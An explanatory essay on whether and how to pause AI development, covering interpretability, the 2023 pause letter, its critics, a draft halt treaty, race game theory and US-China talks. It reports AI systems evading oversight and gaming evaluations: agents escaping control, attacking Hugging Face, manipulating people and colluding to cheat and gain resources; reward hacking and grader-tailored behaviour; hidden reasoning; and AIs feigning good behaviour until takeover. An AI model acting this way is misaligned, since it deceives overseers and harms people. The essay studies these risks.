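If developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity, they would not have to guess at them from its behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to translate that activity into words. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the activity in text, and a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the text alone. Descriptions that leave out too much lead to bad reconstructions, so the descriptions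 become more informative over training. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so. The method does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that by December 2026 the team was prioritising research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The full account has proved difficult, but translating networks' internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels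 and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

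MIRI expected interpretability to fall short. It argues that a dangerous AI would have no separate "badness" circuits to find, because the same machinery makes it both dangerous and useful. It also warns that developers who train against suspicious thoughts may only teach a model to hide them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that partial tools can still reveal things that a model's behaviour conceals. On this evidence, more time would help, because researchers could use a halt to keep improving these tools on existing models, without each new generation making the job harder.

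### One try or many

MIRI's last step has drawn the most objections. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between the time before an AI can kill everyone and the time after the "greatest and most central difficulty". Barnett and colleagues expect a gradual transition instead. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world, and argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, when their failures will be survivable and developers can correct them. OpenAI's models became much easier to control in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anybody discovering a general solution to alignment. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk, likewise thought the argument for a single try depended on a sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares had not defended.

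Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow growth doesn't help if the final stage is still different from the earlier ones. In their analogy, people enslave young dragons, which would roast their masters once grown, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave. A better comparison, from MIRI's essay, is that watching someone hold power in a board game reveals little about whether to trust them with great power. An AI that wanted to take over would have an obvious reason to behave well until it could.

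Critics can accept that the final stage is different and still deny that the difference matters for the methods in question. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. But such a machine doesn't detect that it is in Australia and behave differently as a result, whereas the late version of o3 did change its behaviour according to what it predicted its grader would reward. A real chance to escape oversight would be a much larger change in circumstances than any in those tests.

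Some critics hope to rely on AIs of roughly human ability, which researchers could study and use before anything stronger arrived. A commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years with such systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. MacAskill similarly asks how anyone can be sure that alignment work will fall short when such AIs could help with it, restrained by safeguards and perhaps offered deals in return for their cooperation. MIRI's objection to relying on unaligned AIs is weakest where people can check the results, as with a computer-verified proof, and much stronger for a proposal about how a superintelligence will behave, which nobody could test without building one.

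Even if these critics are right, their arguments support a different kind of halt. A threefold reduction in MIRI's 90 percent would still leave a 30 percent chance of takeover. Nor are the three years guaranteed, because AIs of human ability could soon be building their successors. To secure that period, governments would have to stop development when such systems arrived and keep it stopped while researchers used them. If AI does advance in small steps, governments could also stop development whenever a serious problem appeared and let it resume once developers had fixed the problem. Both would be conditional pauses, probably much shorter than the one MIRI wants.

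### The year after the book

The book's first anniversary came after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount that agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May. By July, some were attacking other companies, including Hugging Face, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents had manipulated people. *One Year Closer* describes groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

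In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues had written that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. As far as anyone knows, that is still true. But MIRI predicts in its fourth step that systems with almost any goal will acquire resources, and these agents were doing so to cheat on tasks.

The same events also count against the idea that there will be no useful warning. Gioino reports that Soares told the podcast the attack on Hugging Face had given him hope, because it had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without any known lasting harm. Barnett and colleagues had predicted this kind of noticeable but survivable failure. But their approach also needs developers to correct each failure before a worse one follows. In the summer of 2026, agents went from escaping inside one company to attacking others in about two months, and the public did not learn how serious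 the attacks had been until August.

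## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The best-known call for a halt asked for far less than MIRI wants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. No major lab paused, but people still use the objections they raised to the letter, often against proposals for very different halts.

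### What the signatories wanted

The signatories wanted a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange one quickly, governments should impose it. Labs and independent experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outsiders would audit the results. Policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. AI development in general would continue. As precedents, the signatories cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

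"Pause Giant AI Experiments" warned about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs as well as superintelligence. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of compute, and responded, "That point is now."

The Decoder listed signatories including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the language-model critic Gary Marcus. Three DeepMind researchers also signed. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total has since passed 31,000.

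Many of these signatories had signed to show support for some other position. When researchers and campaigners held a written debate about pauses later in 2023, the organisers could find nobody to defend a six-month one. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might have stopped nothing. The proposed six months ended that September, by which time Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

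### The article in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He argued that if people held AI to the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, they would close the whole field the next day.

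In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the moratorium, and should fear a war less than the breach. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. The article came up at a White House press briefing. One reader objected that a prominent figure was now calling for pre-emptive strikes, possibly against nuclear powers.

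Enforcing an international ban depends on what states would do to a state that ignored it, so Yudkowsky was more honest than most advocates of a ban. But a voluntary six-month pause didn't need such a threat, and the article made it easier to confuse the two proposals. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the written debate, quoted the airstrike line when listing the likely consequences of a pause that only some countries joined.

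### Learning from stronger models

Belrose's main objections were that a pause would weaken alignment research, cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and push AI work towards people who cared less about safety.

The first argument rests on the idea that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Developers watch what a model does, work out what went wrong, correct it and watch again. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. She wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. She did not count jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into saying something harmful, as alignment failures, because a well-meaning assistant can be gullible.

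She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study then, so they worked on theory and toy experiments, and MIRI admitted that its theoretical work failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

Later events support part of this argument. Researchers learned how models cheat on long programming tasks because companies built models that could attempt them, which a lasting freeze at GPT-4 would have prevented. But observing a failure is only the first step in Belrose's loop, and the later steps have been slow. METR described reward hacking in detail in June 2025, and a year later Gui still found recent models searching for the answers to their tests. When a new model comes out every few months, researchers see more failures but have less time to understand each one.

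The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weak, because researchers in a pause would still have had GPT-4. There was more to learn from models of roughly that capability than Belrose thought. In 2025, OpenAI was still surprised when a change to its training made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage their impulses.

Belrose's objection depends on researchers having little left to learn from existing models. Even if she was right about 2023, the objection gets weaker as models get stronger, so it is an argument about when to pause.

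### The jump at the end

Belrose's second objection is about overhang, the unused potential in chips or algorithms that builds up during a pause. She pointed out that the letter would not have stopped anyone from making better chips. At the rate of the previous 15 years, a dollar buys twice as much computation every two and a half years, which makes AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that improvement immediately. She thought nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment came from such jumps, because nobody would have time to observe and correct the intermediate models.

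The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Suppose chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is close to Belrose's rate, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Multiplying these factors gives the annual growth in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware.

| What stops, and for how long | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute waiting at the end |
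|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only, six months | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | about 2 times |
| Training runs only, two years | 1.7 times | 9 times | about 15 times |
| Training runs and algorithm research, two years | 1.7 times | none | about 1.7 times |

These figures assume a fixed number of chips, so they would be higher if companies kept building data centres. However, the 15 may be too high, because researchers test some new algorithms in large training runs, which the pause would forbid.

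On these assumptions, the pause the letter asked for would have left only a small overhang. Most of the overhang in the longer case comes from algorithms, although Belrose's figures were about hardware. A government worried about a jump would do better to restrict algorithm research than chip-making, but research is harder to police.

The same 15-fold improvement would also have arrived over those two years without a pause, and developers would have used it as it came. A pause that ended abruptly would therefore put the world roughly where it would have been by then, but people would have lost the chance to study the models in between. A regulator could restore most of that chance by allowing the increase in about four doublings, with tests after each. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage anything so careful. She may be right, but that is a reason to set the terms for ending the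 pause in the original law.

She also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, partly because each further gain in capability takes a larger increase in compute. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023. If AI progress is now speeding up because AI helps to build its successors, as Amodei believes, a sudden jump could happen even without a pause, and avoiding that jump becomes a reason to slow down.

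### Where the work would go

Belrose's third objection is that a realistic pause would cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would move abroad, or stay home and train models remotely on foreign chips. Governments outside the pause would try to attract these researchers. Companies in participating countries would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety researchers there would have to wait for officials to approve their experiments.

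The letter's signatories had asked for a pause that covered all key actors, so this objection is about feasibility and applies to the partial pause they would probably have got. How much it matters depends on who stays out. Researchers can move easily, but they would still need chips, and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell to them. China's absence would weaken a pause much more than the absence of most other countries would.

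The relocation and overhang objections also can't both apply at full strength to the same pause. A large overhang builds up when nearly everyone stops, whereas relocation is a problem when many don't. If work continues abroad, developers there put better chips and algorithms to use as they appear and keep learning from stronger models. Belrose could accept this, because she opposed partial and global pauses for different reasons. She expected development to move elsewhere under a partial pause, and feared that a global one would need a government powerful enough to become a tyranny.

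Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was more torn. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. The pause would cover more capable general models, the algorithms behind them and the production of the most useful chips. It would end when developers could show how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and might have to start again soon afterwards.

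He worried that campaigning for this would produce a "partial pause" instead. A ban on large training runs that didn't restrict work on algorithms and chips could lead to very fast progress and a fiercer international race, as in the 15-times case. A badly written law might rely on trust, so that cautious people would stop and careless ones would continue.

Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on training runs above the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risks. He would have accepted this partial pause without foreign participation or any restriction on algorithms and chips, because it would signal to other countries that the danger was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence.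 The two cases differ mainly in whether the pause would last, and neither would restrict algorithms or chips.

Karnofsky doubted that a large coalition would form around an immediate pause, so he promoted responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit in advance to pause if their models become dangerous before their protections are ready. People who thought the danger was remote could support these policies because they expected that the condition would never be met. He added that such policies would not be enough without regulation.

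### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, feared that a pause would last too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause might also become permanent. Nobody could prove that a new model wasn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, giving politicians another reason not to restart development.

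He acknowledged that his precedents were mixed. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), while bans on human cloning have lasted. The letter's demand for safety beyond a reasonable doubt could well have been hard to meet. However, anyone who agrees with MIRI would consider it a success if a pause lasted until researchers met such a standard.

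Barnett also argued that enforcing a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He noted that, by one estimate of the human brain's computation, training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if governments made chips ten times more expensive, ordinary progress would cancel that out in about a decade. Algorithms also improve through small experiments and published papers, and to stop that progress governments would have to suppress what people now regard as free speech.

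The same fear was still current in November 2026. After Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). This seems exaggerated for a short pause, because inspectors would need to watch large data centres and the chip trade, not everybody's laptop. Barnett's argument depends on training becoming cheap, so it gets stronger with every year the pause continues. He was undecided about brief pauses.

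Supporters of a halt reply that countries restrict nuclear material without a world government. Unlike nuclear material, though, AI development becomes cheaper and easier to hide every year, so the comparison works better for the first years of a halt than for the later ones.

Belrose put the chance of a catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent. On those figures a global pause is plainly a bad bet. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if people built it soon. Even someone who put that chance at 30 percent would have to reject the pause if they accepted Belrose's figure for tyranny, unless they thought tyranny much less bad than losing control to AI. Her argument therefore depends more on the tyranny figure,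 which she offered only as a rough estimate, than on her optimism about alignment. She allowed that an ordinary treaty with inspections might work, but thought enforcement would very probably need some form of global government.

### What the time would be for

Besides warning that a pause could do harm, critics complain that the time would be wasted. Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause would allow time to work out how to build AI safely and to get the right regulations in place. Critics ask what researchers would do on the first day.

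Amodei thinks that in 2023 nobody had a good answer. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, so studying their alignment was like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are worth slowing down to study. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

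Amodei is right that the models of 2026 are far better subjects for alignment research. But much of what the letter's signatories wanted to do in 2023 did not involve experiments on models. Governments could have spent the six months tracking chips and setting up regulators, however primitive the models were. Amodei's own plan for pacing AI begins by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which resembles the independent auditing the signatories had asked for. And even in 2023, Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a great deal from the models they had.

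MIRI goes further in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that the need for models to study was a somewhat better argument in 2015, but says that existing models could now occupy researchers "for decades". In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened its users, and MIRI points out that nobody knows exactly why. Belrose had suggested that too much training to resist manipulation can lead a model to treat users as enemies. Researchers could investigate whether she was right without a stronger model. Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so they had at least one alarming failure to study before the letter appeared.

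Researchers would have plenty to study during a pause, but they would also need a plan. MIRI, which regards the current way of building AI as a dead end for alignment, does have one. It would use the time to learn how intelligence works and find a different way to build AI. This would require a very long halt, so Barnett's worries about enforcement apply again.

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opposed an immediate pause after Senator Sanders quoted him in a call for one. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports his reply that pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. He said computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a pause, and he thought a global pause would be hard to sustain. He would support one later, to make sure that the AIs about to start an explosive period of self-improvement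 were well monitored, aligned, and able to align their successors.

This is an argument for saving the pause until researchers could use much more capable AIs, when it would do the most good. One supporter of such a plan compared it with the default, in which people might have a few months with these AIs and spend about 7 percent of their effort on safety. In a two-year pause, they would spend 70 percent. That is ten times as long at ten times the effort, or about 100 times as much work. He guessed that it would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half. The guess is informal, and the reduction is modest for so much extra work, but few other measures seem likely to achieve as much.

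Waiting for the right moment to pause is risky if nobody can recognise it or act on it quickly. *AI pause*, an essay in favour of stopping as soon as possible, argues that governments could not stop development as soon as they decided to, so AI would keep advancing while they tried. It also argues that a first pause would make a second more likely, because people would have seen that one was possible, so a pause need not be saved for later.

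The right moment to pause also depends on how fast AI is improving. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thought it was too early to pause. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, over the next three years, a feedback loop in AI research would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought this more likely than not and expected AI to fully automate AI research in 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, a government that wanted to pause at Patel's moment would have to start preparing immediately.

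Paul Christiano has answered Patel's question more specifically. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment were ready for the next step, and put the effort into those two instead. He thinks going ahead at full speed has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. His proposal also addresses the larger part of the overhang, since in the two-year example algorithms contribute a factor of 9 to the 15-fold total and chips a factor of only 1.7.

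People who agree on what the extra time is for still disagree about how much is needed. Amodei has in mind an extra year or two, but at the end of November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains why the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. The group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the work, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group also wants the United States to use the pause to negotiate an international deal.

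## A draft treaty and the race objection

Any international deal to stop AI development has to overcome the race objection, which is that whoever stops hands the lead to a rival who doesn't. People in both government and industry make this objection. The US Treasury says that China won't pause, and Amodei, quoted by Lifland, says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

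The objection can hold even if China's leaders are cautious and superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose both governments would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced. Each might still do better by racing, because it would probably win if the other stopped and would at least have a chance if the other raced. Both would therefore race and end up worse off than if they had stopped, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

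The race objection has two possible answers. A treaty could make racing hard to hide and leave any country that tried it worse off. Or governments may have misjudged their interests, because a race could be so dangerous that even the likely winner would do better to stop.

### What the treaty would limit

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit training compute, which inspectors can measure. They set the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

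Much of that margin may already be gone. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since early 2025, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-R1 using about half the compute ceiling. In early 2025, that would have taken about four times the ceiling. The treaty's technical body could lower the ceiling immediately, but the United States and China would have to approve the change within 30 days.

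The draft treaty would set a lower cap of 10²³ operations on any further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

For new training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to agree in writing before the run started.

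None of this would work if people could train models in secret, so each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal run on a cluster below the limit would be impractically slow. Very few hobbyists own that many chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Inspectors would watch them with cameras and power meters and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training one with the methods of 2025. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

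New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility.

The limits on research are the most unusual part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues admit that such limits are normally a bad idea. The limits would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, which would make the compute ceiling meaningless, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, which would help people avoid inspection. They would also cover the design of more efficient chips, which would let a hidden data centre use less electricity. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear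 weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Members could keep their own chips under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. A member that attacked would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

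This resembles the strikes on data centres that Yudkowsky called for in 2023, but with rules to limit them. Scher and colleagues describe it explicitly because they think the treaty depends on deterrence. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

These precedents involve strong countries attacking a weaker one. The threat would be much less believable between the United States and China, and the treaty's procedures would not help much either. A country would normally have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council had unanimously approved the inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each country could also reject individual inspectors.

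Each country would therefore depend on its own intelligence agencies, as the drafters expect. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country could do little in response except leave the treaty and start racing. The treaty would last between these two countries only as long as both preferred a halt to a race.

The treaty would have no end date, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather plan for a long halt that governments could shorten. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and others could still act against it afterwards. Such rules have limits. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The drafters mention but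 leave out a stronger option that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips remotely.

They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the will, though this is more a hope than an argument. In the meantime, they suggest smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and sharing the locations of large data centres. The draft at least shows that the race objection doesn't settle the question, because governments that wanted a halt would have specific ways to check on each other.

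### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that a state could want a halt for purely selfish reasons. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −C, where C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning.

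A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins avoids this risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win. How much less depends on σ, which represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is high, the winner is determined more by luck and less by speed.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, the model multiplies its odds by e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, which raises its chance to 82 percent. Against a rival that pauses, a state can therefore expect 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. Pausing is better once C is above about 1.59. The expected payoffs for three values of C are:

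| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

In the model, the race objection is correct when C is 1, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. When C is 3, a state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause is stable if each expects the other to keep to it. When C is above about 8.86, for example 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races.

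In this example, a C of 1.59 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. A government that believed losing control meant extinction would surely set C above 1.59, and probably above 8.86. The race objection is therefore strongest for people who expect a loss of control to be survivable, or who think defeat by China would be almost as bad as extinction.

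The thresholds change when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both states race or both pause, it should pause at any value of C, because racing adds more risk than advantage. The other state would still race unless C were above about 3.9, since racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With equal states, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.59 to about 0.8. Doubling σ instead has a similar effect.

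The model makes pausing more attractive than it would be under MIRI's treaty, because in the model a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. Under a long ban, nobody would win for decades. If a state valued that outcome no more than a safe defeat, racing against a rival that obeyed the ban would be worse than obeying it only if C exceeded 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. That is still a low figure for extinction, but a government would have to take the danger much more seriously to reach it.

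### Disagreement and distrust

Governments' actions depend on what they believe C to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived value of C is rising. They cite opinion polls, expert warnings, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, those of the US and China. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi was more measured, saying the technology must develop under human control.

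Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their payoffs suggest that one unworried government is enough to cause a race its rival doesn't want. If one government puts C at 1 and its equally capable rival puts it at 3, the first will race whatever its rival does, so the second does better to race too. If the second put C at 10, it would pause anyway, but the first would still race. Persuading the less worried government could therefore achieve more than improving the terms of a treaty.

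Two governments that agree about the danger still have to trust each other. With C at 3, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48 percent chance that its rival is pausing too. With C at 2, the chance has to be at least 79 percent. If neither can check, both may race because each expects the other to. Inspections don't have to be perfect to prevent this, but they have to be better when governments are less afraid of a catastrophe.

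### What inspectors could detect

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how hard it would be to find hidden data centres of different sizes. The table lists these estimates alongside the time each site would need to complete a training run at the treaty's ceiling and one a hundred times larger, assuming the chips work as efficiently as in the 16-chip example.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Could others find them? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
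|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |

Investigators can identify the largest sites by their size and electricity use. To find smaller ones, they would need sales records, informants and interviews with technicians.

A country could therefore break the ceiling with an undetected cluster. But to go far beyond the ceiling within a few months, the country would need a site that foreign intelligence agencies could probably locate. For now, counting chips works best against the largest and most dangerous training runs.

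Better algorithms would undermine this. If they kept improving threefold a year, in a little over four years the hidden 1,000-chip site could do in 12 days what would take it three years now. Algorithmic progress is also much harder to see than a data centre, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make a discovery and keep it in their heads.

The treaty would therefore monitor people as well as machines. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The small number of researchers makes this more practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials would also test the models that developers trained with permission. A model that was much better than its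 compute should allow would suggest that someone had found a better algorithm. But officials could not detect a discovery this way if a country used it only in secret.

Advances in AI are making a halt harder to verify. It is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought the risk from existing models was manageable because those of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A treaty signed now would probably have to regulate what people do with finished models, which the drafters hoped to avoid because it requires more intrusive monitoring. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating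 the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

### Pausing before there is a treaty

The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause immediately, before any treaty is agreed. Lifland hopes the pause would show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a deal. The MIRI draft is one of the group's two models for that deal. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well.

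This is a good answer to people who are certain China would refuse, because it would test that claim, and the United States could resume development if China did refuse. But the test would use up some of the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. Chinese negotiators who wanted to catch up could prolong the talks. The plan depends on American officials recognising within months that talks have failed, and arms negotiations usually take much longer than that.

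### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about stopping it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about systems that greatly exceed human ability. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps towards cooperation important.

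The incident channel resembles the hotline that Scher and colleagues suggested as an early step. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

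In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. It could still help with a later treaty, since officials who share testing methods may come to agree more about the danger.

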